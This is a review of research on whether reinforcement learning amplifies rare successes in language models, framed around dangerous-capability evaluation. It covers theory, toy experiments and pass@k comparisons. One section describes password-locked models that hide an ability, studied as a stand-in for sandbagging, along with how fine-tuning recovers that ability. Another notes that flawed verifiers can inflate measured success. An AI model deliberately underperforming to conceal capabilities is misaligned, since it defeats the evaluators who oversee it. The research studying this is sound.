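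To reduce the average error over many tasks, a trainer has to deal with the hard ones too. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu account for this with the "likelihood quantile", the value of α that a fraction ε of tasks fall at or below. Suppose a model starts with a success rate of at least 1% on 90% of tasks and close to zero on the rest. Reducing its average error to 15% takes on the order of 100/γ² queries, because the trainer can ignore the tasks where the model starts close to zero. Reducing it to 5% can take exponentially many queries.

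They illustrated the barrier with a small artificial model and 32 types of input. On four of these types, the model's initial chance of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. Training on final results raised its success rate on types where it started higher, but left the rate at zero on those four. This is expected, since the model made only about 128,000 attempts at each type. They also compared a language model, Qwen3-8B, with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. The trained version did better over most of the range of difficulty, but both failed completely on the hardest problems. That comparison is weaker evidence for a barrier, because each model had 64 attempts per problem, and 64 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.6%.

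The theorem rests on three assumptions that don't hold for real language models:

- The model is linear. Training changes only a final layer of weights and leaves the rest of the network fixed.
- Each task has exactly one correct answer. A real network attack or computer program can succeed in many ways, and its success rate is the combined probability of all of them.
- One setting of the weights gives the correct next token a higher score than every alternative, by at least the margin γ, on every task. The model must therefore be able to represent a perfect solution before training begins.

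The exact formula is therefore a poor guide to how much training a real model needs. The inverse relationship is more trustworthy, because a model has to find a success before it can learn from it.

### How checking each step changes the problem

The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps because the model has to get every step right before it receives any reward. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If a verifier can check each step as the model takes it, the model needs two tries per step on average, or about 40 in total.

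Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that rewarding individual steps (process rewards) has this effect in their model. In the worst case, the number of queries depends on N · k instead of k^N. In the example with 128 tokens and 32 options, that is 4,096 instead of more than 10^192, before dividing by γ². In their artificial experiment, process rewards raised the chance of success on the four types of input where training on final results had not.

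This result is directly relevant to models that have the component skills but never complete the task. Such a model may have a negligible chance of completing the whole task but a substantial chance of getting the next step right when the earlier steps are correct. AISI already records how many of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" a model completes, and a trainer could use such a count as a reward.

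The proof assumes a verifier that never errs and can tell whether a partial answer is correct so far. It also treats each step as a single token, which a model can guess with probability at least 1/k. A step in a cyberattack or a laboratory protocol may take hundreds of tokens of skilled work. If the model lacks the skill for such a step, it will almost never complete it by guessing, and a reward for that step will be as hard to earn as a reward for the whole task.

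### Coverage and the cost of searching

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the resources needed to generate attempts from those needed to grade them. They measure coverage by comparing the base model with the best model that training could produce, subject to a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each response, they divide the best model's probability of writing it by the base model's. The coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios, so a higher coefficient means worse coverage. If the best model writes a particular solution half the time and the base model writes it 0.1% of the time, the coefficient is at least 500.

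They proved that, in the worst case, a training algorithm must generate at least about as many responses as the coefficient, up to a limit set by the penalty. It can avoid this only by grading a substantial fraction of all possible responses. Their proof uses a case with a single good response that the base model rarely produces. The algorithm can either draw samples until that response appears or search blindly through the possible settings of the weights, which takes exponentially long when there are many weights.

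The number of responses that need grading can be much smaller than the number generated. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that generates many responses but grades only those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already graded. The number of grades needed depends mainly on the number of features, not on coverage. If this worked for real tasks, it would matter most where grading is expensive, such as when it requires laboratory work.

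This seems to conflict with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's finding that the number of reward queries itself grows as success becomes rarer. The two results rest on different assumptions about how much can be learned from a failed attempt. Foster and colleagues assume that rewards vary smoothly with a response's features, so the score of a mediocre response helps locate better ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that every answer but one scores zero, so a failure provides almost no information. Tasks scored by whether a flag is captured are closer to this all-or-nothing setting, while tasks that award partial credit are closer to the one Foster and colleagues study.

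Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied how a model acquires coverage. They measure coverage by the fraction of good responses, drawn from a reference distribution, that the model makes at least N times less likely than the reference does. They proved that best-of-n with about N attempts works if and only if this fraction is small. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. The link between success in repeated sampling and success in training therefore remains partly a conjecture for RL on real models.

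They also found that how accurately a model predicts text, the usual measure of progress in pre-training, can be misleading about coverage. In a small experiment with models that searched for paths through graphs, this measure kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage was the better predictor of pass@N when N was large. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's general quality that it will find a particular rare solution in a practical number of attempts, and has to sample from the model to find out.

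### Transfer, shared skills and imperfect verifiers

In the one-task model, the success rate on a task rises only through successes on that task. Real training updates weights that all tasks share, so success on one task can raise the success rate on another. When Decugis and colleagues trained a model to fix software problems, its average success rate rose from 44% to 74% on the training tasks and from 44% to 77% on tasks it had never trained on. Most of the improvement on any one task came from training on the others.

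Transfer could let amplification take much less training than 1/p implies. If training on related tasks multiplied the odds of success on every task by four, a task at 1% would rise to about 4% even if the model never succeeded at it during training. But hard tasks may benefit less. Decugis and colleagues found that training on plain average reward improved easy tasks more than hard ones. In their fitted model, the factor by which the success rate grows is about 40% smaller for each tenfold drop in the starting rate. Their unseen tasks also closely resembled the training tasks, and the average starting rate was 44%, so the experiment doesn't show how much a hazardous task at 1% would gain from training on harmless tasks that are only loosely related to it.

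Training on easier tasks can also make harder ones learnable. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer could already carry out each operation but had to learn to chain them together. When all the chains were long, the learning signal was exponentially small at the start. When the training set included chains of many lengths, the model learned the short ones first, which made slightly longer ones learnable. Large gaps between lengths caused long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

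A model that never succeeds at a hard task may therefore learn it through outcome rewards if the trainer can supply easier versions of graded difficulty, so we can't tell from a zero score on one task what training could achieve. This is consistent with the base model barrier, whose exponential scaling is a worst case.

Having the right skills is not always enough. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies a model that has to choose among existing skills at each step. Training makes the model pick a skill more often if picking it raises the chance of final success, and less often if picking it lowers that chance. When the correct skill has a clear enough advantage at every step, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the number of steps.

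Training can have the opposite effect on a weak model. Suppose the model usually fails even after taking the correct first step, while a crude shortcut succeeds occasionally but more often. Training then suppresses the correct first step. Barzilai and colleagues proved that outcome rewards can make a weak base model settle on the wrong combination of skills, even when it could represent the right one. Their count of training rounds also excludes the attempts needed to find each success, because they assume that the trainer resamples each task until an attempt succeeds.

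*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites research showing that even when GRPO raises a model's overall success rate, correct responses that weren't sampled during training can become less likely. It also cites a finding that the starting success rate alone doesn't determine how training will affect performance on a task.

Most of these theorems also assume a perfect verifier, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave noisy responses as an open problem. Random errors are the milder problem. If t and f are again the chances that the verifier accepts a correct attempt and a wrong one, the average reward is f + (t − f)p and its gradient is (t − f)∇p. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones therefore shrinks the average gradient by 20% without changing its direction. Each update also becomes noisier, especially when most of the attempts the verifier accepts are wrong.

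Verifier errors are more serious when they are consistent. Suppose a model gives correct answers 0.1% of the time and one particular kind of wrong answer 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts both. If training adjusts a separate score for each kind of answer, maximizing plain average reward strengthens the wrong kind about ten times as fast, because it appears ten times as often. The wrong kind eventually makes up nearly all of the model's output, and the true success rate stays near 0.1%. Self-training on the accepted answers keeps the original ratio of correct to wrong answers, so about 9% of the output ends up correct. Under either method, the measured success rate approaches 100%.

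## Controlled experiments that fix the starting success rate

Nobody knows exactly what a large language model has learned from its training data, so it is hard to tell why a model succeeds at a new task 1% of the time. Some researchers avoid this problem by teaching a small model skills they have chosen. They measure its success rate before and after further training to see whether rare successes become common, as the theory predicts, and what happens when the model starts with none.

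### Two operations on five digits

Qu taught models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns 82134 into 12134. Each problem takes two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. A program checks every intermediate string and the final one, so lucky guesses almost never count as successes.

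Qu fine-tuned three small models to several starting points. Some versions learned only F, and others learned F and G separately. Some of each kind then also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems. Before RL, every version made 64 attempts at each of 150 problems kept out of training. All versions then received the same 150 GRPO updates, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives some of the results, and its figures after RL are averages over three runs.

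| Model | Skills taught before RL | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.5% | 9.3% | 39.9% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
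| Gemma-3-1B | F and G | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| All three | F | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A short training run raised the success rate of this version of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.5% to 40%, which is the clearest support for treating a low success rate as a warning. Someone who tried the model once before that training would almost certainly have seen it fail.

However, the starting rate did not predict the result well. Another version of the same model started at 4.6% and ended at 31%, lower than the version that started at 0.5%. The 0.5% version had solved 14 of the 150 problems at least once, while the 4.6% version had solved 11. Rare successes spread over more problems may help training more than frequent successes on a few, but a difference of three problems is too small to establish this.

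Training raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 6.4% to 45%. It also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 18% to 48%, so the trained model could solve problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. Pass@1 and pass@64 were close after training because the model solved some problems almost every time and the rest almost never.

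Two models that both score zero before training can respond very differently to it. The versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B that knew both operations but had seen no mixed examples carried out F and G almost perfectly when asked for one at a time. Both failed all 9,600 attempts at the held-out problems. After identical training, Qwen3-1.7B still scored zero, while Gemma-3-1B scored 48%.

Qu found a likely reason in Gemma's training logs. Before training, the model had solved six of the 2,000 RL problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six exactly once, its success rate was about 0.005%, and 9,600 attempts would produce no successes about 64% of the time. So the evaluation was too small to reliably detect the successes that training later amplified. Qu looked for them only after seeing the result, so the explanation still needs to be tested by counting such successes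 before training and then predicting the outcome.

### Measuring the three cases

Qu designed this experiment to test a way of sorting tasks before training by two measurements. One is how often the model completes the whole task, measured as pass@k at the largest k the budget allows. The other is how well it performs each necessary step when the evaluator supplies the correct intermediate state and names the operation. Qu scores a model by its weakest step, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail.

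The two scores place a task in one of the three cases introduced earlier. In amplification, where both scores are high, Qu expects training to raise pass@1 sharply and pass@k at large k much less, since the model could already find most solutions with enough attempts. In the composition-limited case, where only the score for the steps is high, successful training should raise both pass@1 and pass@k at large k. The versions that learned only F were acquisition-limited, meaning both scores were low, and they stayed at zero in all three models.

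The evaluator must choose the cutoffs for "high" and "low" before training, and Qu gives no rule for choosing them. The measurements can also be misleading. The held-out test would have classified Gemma as composition-limited even though a few complete successes were available for training.

A model can also complete a task while failing tests of the steps. Qu treats this as a sign of a measurement problem. The model may have memorised the answer or found a different route, or the test of a step may be flawed. In the experiment, the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that rose from 0.5% to 40% had seen G only inside mixed problems, and it got G right 1% of the time when asked for it alone. An evaluator who tested the operations separately would have concluded that the model lacked a necessary skill. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that testing the steps improves predictions beyond counting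 complete successes.

### When separate skills are not enough

Several other experiments have tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model two kinds of arithmetic problem and then trained it with RL on chains of three to five such problems. RL extended the skill to longer chains when the model had already seen chains of two, but brought no improvement when it had seen no chains, even though the model could solve each part.

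Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with an earlier experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which RL taught a model to combine functions it had learned one at a time. Qu's results suggest how both findings could be right. Two models with the same separate skills can differ in whether they ever combine them by accident during training, and a few accidental combinations may be enough for RL to teach the model to combine them reliably.

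Results in mathematics are similar. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills through RL mostly failed at problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, although training on the combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

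Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that take two to ten operations. RL on problems just beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were ones the model had already mastered or were far too hard for it.

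A second experiment varied how many simple problems from an unfamiliar story setting the model saw before RL. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the earlier training data, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. These percentages are shares of training text, so they don't show what starting success rate RL needs. But the results show that a small amount of relevant data can determine whether later training works. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified model, which learns efficiently if long worked solutions are not exponentially rare in its earlier training data.

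### Similar starting rates with different results

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues set the starting rate more directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). They chose one line from a film and measured how often several models wrote it exactly. They then fine-tuned copies of each model to write the line more often, and trained all of them with a reward for writing it.

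Within each model, a higher starting rate led to a much higher final rate. Qwen3-1.7B reached 98.7% from a start of 14%, but only 10% from 0.48%. Qwen2-1.5B reached 92.5% from 8%, but only 0.7% from 0.3%. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5%, showed no visible progress for about 40 training steps, and then rose to 99.9%. Qwen3-8B never wrote the line in 10,000 attempts before training and was still at zero afterward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the same contrast on another artificial task, where every training method worked from a start of about 20% and all failed from zero.

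Clay and colleagues count the run that started at 0.48% as a failure. However, its success rate rose 20-fold, as it would in the slow early phase of a successful run, so longer training might have continued the rise. Qu's model went from 0.5% to 40%, and the difference is probably due to the number of tasks. Qu's problems all use the same two operations, so a success on one helps with the others, whereas a model that has to produce one particular line has no easier related problems to learn from.

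The researchers found a similar obstacle on a single competition math problem. Outcome-reward RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate from 4% to only 10%. When they also gave partial credit for intermediate steps, the same model reached 92%. A small gain from outcome rewards therefore doesn't prove that the model can't learn the task.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the sharpest mismatch between the starting success rate and the result of training. Their problems use a number system with 11 elements whose names are scrambled. Half of the problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, while the other half give the result instead and ask for the starting number. The researchers taught one version of the model to reason only forwards and another to reason both forwards and backwards, then trained both with RL on longer problems.

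The forwards-only version's success rate started at 57% and ended at 58%. The version with both methods started lower, at 47%, and ended at 96%. Before RL, it used one of the two methods at random, and RL trained it to use the one that suits each kind of problem. The forwards-only version couldn't improve this way because it had no better method to switch to.

On problems that ask for the starting number, the forwards-only version succeeded 10.7% of the time before training and 11.0% after. With only 11 possible answers, blind guessing succeeds 9% of the time, so most of these successes were probably luck. Rewarding a lucky guess on one problem doesn't help the model guess right on the next. Anthropic's 2023 rule would still have treated a 10% success rate as a good candidate for amplification.

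### Abilities hidden behind a password

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, who tried to create a weak or incomplete ability, Greenblatt and colleagues started with a complete one and hid it. They fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiments, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated one with a billion parameters. The team then tried to recover the good answers without using the password.

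Researchers created password-locked models in 2024 to test whether fine-tuning would expose an ability that ordinary prompting misses, including one that a model deliberately hides. Researchers still use these models as a test bed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a version whose internal representations are altered to make the ability harder to recover.

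Greenblatt and colleagues found that on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Krasheninnikov (2024), one of the researchers, said in the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that eight demonstrations restored most of it on competition mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

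The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from a mediocre model, it outperformed that model but often stayed well below its own performance with the password, no matter how many answers they used.

The researchers also tried to recover the ability without demonstrations, using only feedback on whether each answer was right. One method was the 50 rounds of expert iteration described earlier. The other repeatedly took two of the model's answers to the same problem and trained it to prefer the better one. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in finding errors in code if the model's locked behaviour was good enough.

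Both methods failed from some of the weaker starting points. A model that imitated a very weak mathematician rarely produced a correct solution, so training had little to reinforce. A model that had learned to output random text when locked never recovered. A few demonstrations of middling quality before RL often solved the problem. These experiments are a clean test of how much the starting rate matters because the researchers locked the same strong model behind different weak behaviours, so the underlying ability stayed the same while the frequency of correct answers varied.

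These results suggest that amplification takes very little training, but they apply to an unusual kind of low score. A locked model can already solve the problem, and training only has to change when it uses that ability. A single example is too little to teach programming, but every correct answer, on any subject, trains a locked model to use the abilities it already has. This would explain why one demonstration can be enough and why unlocking spreads between subjects.

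A model that has only half learned an ability has no such switch. It may succeed on one problem because it knows a particular trick and fail on the next because it lacks another. Each success then strengthens only part of the skill, so building the whole skill takes many different successes. The same 1% success rate could come from either kind of model, and the amount of training needed to raise it could differ enormously.

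Greenblatt and colleagues found that how an ability is hidden affects how easily it returns. In a test with very small models, those trained from scratch to be locked needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that were already capable when they were locked, although the total was still small. The researchers also warn that they had deliberately trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, which may have made it easier to bring back than an ability picked up incidentally.

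Clay and colleagues also removed the behaviour altogether from some models, rather than hiding it, by fine-tuning them against writing the film line until they never produced it in 10,000 attempts. RL that rewarded the complete line left all of these models at zero. One was a version of Qwen2-7B, a model that had reached 99.9% when the researchers left its starting rate alone.

### Rewarded problems that models still fail to learn

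*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) tracked individual mathematics problems through RL and found many on which the model produced correct answers and earned rewards but never improved. The experiments with strings and passwords suggest that training can amplify any success it samples, and this finding is the main evidence against that.

They called a problem hard if the model's initial success rate was below 10%. They trained the model until its accuracy on separate test problems stopped rising, then had it attempt each hard problem 32 times. If the success rate was still below 10%, and at least one attempt during training had earned a reward, they classed the problem as unlearnable. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed.

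| Model | Hard problems learned | Hard problems rewarded but not learned | Hard problems with no reward in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The models earned rewards on the remaining problems in every run but learned them only in some. Of the rewarded problems with the same result in every run, the models failed to learn about half. It is less surprising when models fail to learn problems that never earn a reward. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a small model failed all 64 attempts on about 7% of 2,000 mathematics problems, and most of these remained unsolved throughout training.

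Chen and colleagues tested whether the unlearnable problems failed to improve because they had too few correct attempts to learn from. They gave every problem the same mix in each update, one correct attempt and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct attempts where necessary. The learnable problems still improved, though more slowly than before, while the unlearnable ones did not. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 attempts per problem in each update, also produced no meaningful gain.

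They also trained the smallest model without RL, by fine-tuning it on 800 correct solutions written by a larger one, including 200 to unlearnable problems. The smaller model improved on the easy and learnable problems but not on the unlearnable ones. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help, and neither did teaching the learnable problems first.

Chen and colleagues then calculated the direction in which correct attempts at each problem would push the model's weights. The directions were similar for easy problems, so practising one helps with others. Those for unlearnable problems differed from the rest of the training set and from one another. The researchers also had GPT-5 write problems similar to the unlearnable ones and break the unlearnable ones into smaller parts. The model learned to solve the parts, but this hardly helped it solve the original problems.

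Chen and colleagues think this happens because the model represents these problems badly. In their account, it has no internal structure connecting them to what it has already learned, and RL can't easily build one. More training before RL may work better. After two models were trained on another 20 billion tokens of text, their directions for hard problems agreed more with those for the rest. But the researchers measured only this agreement, not whether the extra training made unlearnable problems learnable.

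Luck may also partly explain why some problems are unlearnable. The verifier checked only the final answer, and another model judged the reasoning behind correct answers to be worse on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones. In one problem, which asked for the volume of a region in space, the model described the region as a square with some impossible corners, multiplied the square's area by an irrelevant fraction, and got the correct answer, 32. Rewarding this attempt teaches the model nothing useful. A lucky answer would also push the weights in an unusual direction, so the measurements of direction can't distinguish luck from poor representation. The failure of fine-tuning on correct solutions is better evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation.

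The word "unlearnable" is also stronger than its definition, since a problem whose success rate rose from 0.5% to 9% would still count as unlearnable. With longer training, the success rate on some of these problems rose sharply, but accuracy on the separate test problems fell, which suggests that the model was memorising answers.

Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that every measured success can be amplified. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, rewarding that success might achieve little. But the proportion of unlearnable problems shouldn't be assumed to hold for dangerous tasks, because Chen and colleagues measured scattered mathematics problems. Someone interested in one kind of cyberattack could train a model on many closely related targets, which is more like Qu's setting.

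### What small models and synthetic tasks leave open

The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models are thought to have. Larger models may represent hard problems better, in which case fewer problems would be unlearnable, but none of these experiments tests that. They also don't show how the number of successes needed changes with model size.

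The way researchers set the starting rate may also make amplification look easier than it is. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a success rate of 0.5% immediately after training on 300 correct solutions to the same kind of problem, so it may have been close to learning the task. A general-purpose model that succeeds 0.5% of the time at an attack it wasn't trained for could be much further from learning it, and the success rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

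Real tasks are also longer and harder to grade than string problems, where a program can check every step and each attempt takes seconds. *What Broke & Why* describes an effort to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software, with about ten commands per attempt. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The run was stable, but after 146 training steps the average reward was 0.18, down from 0.20 near the start, and the model could fix no new bugs. It had only about 280 bugs to train on, and a single reward at the end of each attempt couldn't show which commands had mattered.

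## Comparisons of language models before and after training on their own successes

Developers have trained many general-purpose language models on the models' own successes at mathematics, programming and search, and have published scores from before and after. These models resemble the ones evaluators test for dangerous capabilities more than models trained on a researcher's puzzle do. The scores leave little doubt that training can make occasional successes more common. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, which affects what an evaluator can conclude from finding no successes.

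### Early rounds of self-training

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, an early version of self-training on successes, and applied it to the written reasoning of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Over repeated rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 69% on common-sense questions and from 3% to 10% on school-level word problems. The method needs some successes to start from, and GPT-2, a smaller model, could not start improving even on arithmetic.

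ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied a similar loop to the larger PaLM 2 models. Most of the improvement on competition mathematics came in the first round. A second round lowered test scores on programming problems, although scores on the training problems kept rising. The researchers suspected overfitting because the programming set was much smaller than the mathematics set.

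### One attempt or hundreds

Outcome-reward RL has since become the standard way to train models on problems with checkable answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, allowing different numbers of attempts per problem. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model's advantage should shrink as attempts increase, because the base model will eventually find the same solutions. Some of the advantage should remain if training makes new problems solvable.

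For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to competition problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. They found the same crossover in models trained for programming and for questions about images.

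Training can improve a model's results with one attempt per problem but worsen them with 100. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

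Yue and colleagues concluded that current outcome-reward RL stays within the limits of the base model. They found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, can go beyond those limits. After training with any of the six RL algorithms they compared, the success rate on one attempt was still far below the share of problems the base model could solve in 256 attempts. So even on problems the base model could sometimes solve, training often left success far from reliable.

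Researchers call this effect "sharpening", but the word can mislead because RL does more than make a model's most likely answers even likelier. It strengthens answers that earn a reward, including ones that were initially unlikely. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a sampling method that only makes the most likely answers likelier, without any training. It improved a 4-billion-parameter base model by about 2 points on an easier mathematics benchmark but brought no consistent gain on problems from AIME, an American school competition. Outcome-reward RL raised the same model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

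The change in behaviour behind such a gain can be small. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write its own answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. However, each one also influenced everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the answers became almost twice as long. This method needs the trained model to supply the tokens, so it can't replace training. But forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain, which shows that a simple change to the prompt can capture part of what training achieves.

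### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The base models' success when given hundreds of attempts may partly reflect luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They had another language model judge each solution's reasoning several times, and inspected some of the doubtful cases by hand.

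They applied this measure to Qwen2.5-32B and a version that other researchers had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. When they counted only final answers, the base model again caught up. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

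Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. For 24 of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution. They found one for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, but six problems are too few to settle the matter. The automatic judge could also be biased against the base model if it rejects sound but unusual solutions, since the base model produces few sound solutions to hard problems and each rejection therefore matters more.

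Programming gives a cleaner comparison because a lucky guess rarely passes a set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL kept its advantage over its starting model on most of six versions of a programming benchmark, even when both had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake other trained models in programming, so the outcome probably depends on how developers train the models.

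Whether RL expands what a model can do may also depend on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL at various points in pre-training. RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32 when they had already fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. Without that fine-tuning, RL raised both, which they describe as an expansion of what the model can do.

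However, 32 attempts are too few to distinguish expansion from amplification. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 3% chance of solving it in 32 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 10%, the chance of solving it in 32 attempts becomes 97%, even though the model could sometimes solve the problem before training. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to base models, and the base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained ones.

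### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens before it answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, October 2026) separates these failures from others. It compares 20 publicly released RL models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the models they started from. All the starting models were "thinking" models, which already write long reasoning before they answer. Each model attempted each physics and mathematics problem eight times under fixed token limits.

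Yang divided each change in the average success rate into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the change from answering within the token limit more or less often.
- **Reliability** is the change from being right more or less often once the model has finished.
- **Reach** covers problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. It is the score the trained model earns on them, minus what the starting model earns on problems that the trained model got wrong eight times.

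For example, suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a success rate of 30%. If training raises the share of finished attempts to 90%, the success rate rises to 45%, even if still only half of the finished attempts are right. The definition of reach includes a subtraction to allow for luck, because each model will solve some problems that the other happened to miss in eight attempts.

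At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models closed most of this gap without further training. A low score may partly reflect a tight token limit, as with AISI's simulated network attack.

The results were different when Yang tested each model at the token limit its developers had used in training. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics attempts at that limit. All 16 trained models became more reliable, which added 3.2 percentage points on average, while finishing more attempts added 0.2. In the other four pairs, the starting model often ran out of tokens. Finishing more attempts added 7.8 points there, and greater reliability added 0.2.

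Reach was much smaller, averaging 0.3 points on physics and never exceeding 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets. Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In the main group of 121, the starting model solved 87 when it had 56 more attempts. In another 22, the trained model was no longer the only one to solve the problem when both models tried again. In nine more, the answers differed only in form. That left three cases from the main group, and two of the other 23 also held up, for a total of five out of 144, or 3.5%.

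To see where the added reliability came from, Yang randomly picked 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model then looked for the step that made the difference. On 12 problems, the difference lay only in answer form or grading. On the others, the language model identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a wrong answer but failed to carry it through.

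This is strong evidence that these 20 training runs mostly amplified existing abilities, but the definition of reach excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it left any of its eight attempts unfinished. Those problems account for roughly a tenth of the gain in pairs where the starting model usually finished, and a third where it often ran out of tokens. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the excluded problems that the trained models got right. Counting all of those problems as new would raise reach to 6.7 points for one model and leave it at or below about 2 points for the others Yang rechecked. Most of the larger models also showed slightly more reach than the smaller ones. Some of that difference came from how the grader treated different forms of the same answer, and it is still unknown whether real reach grows with model size.

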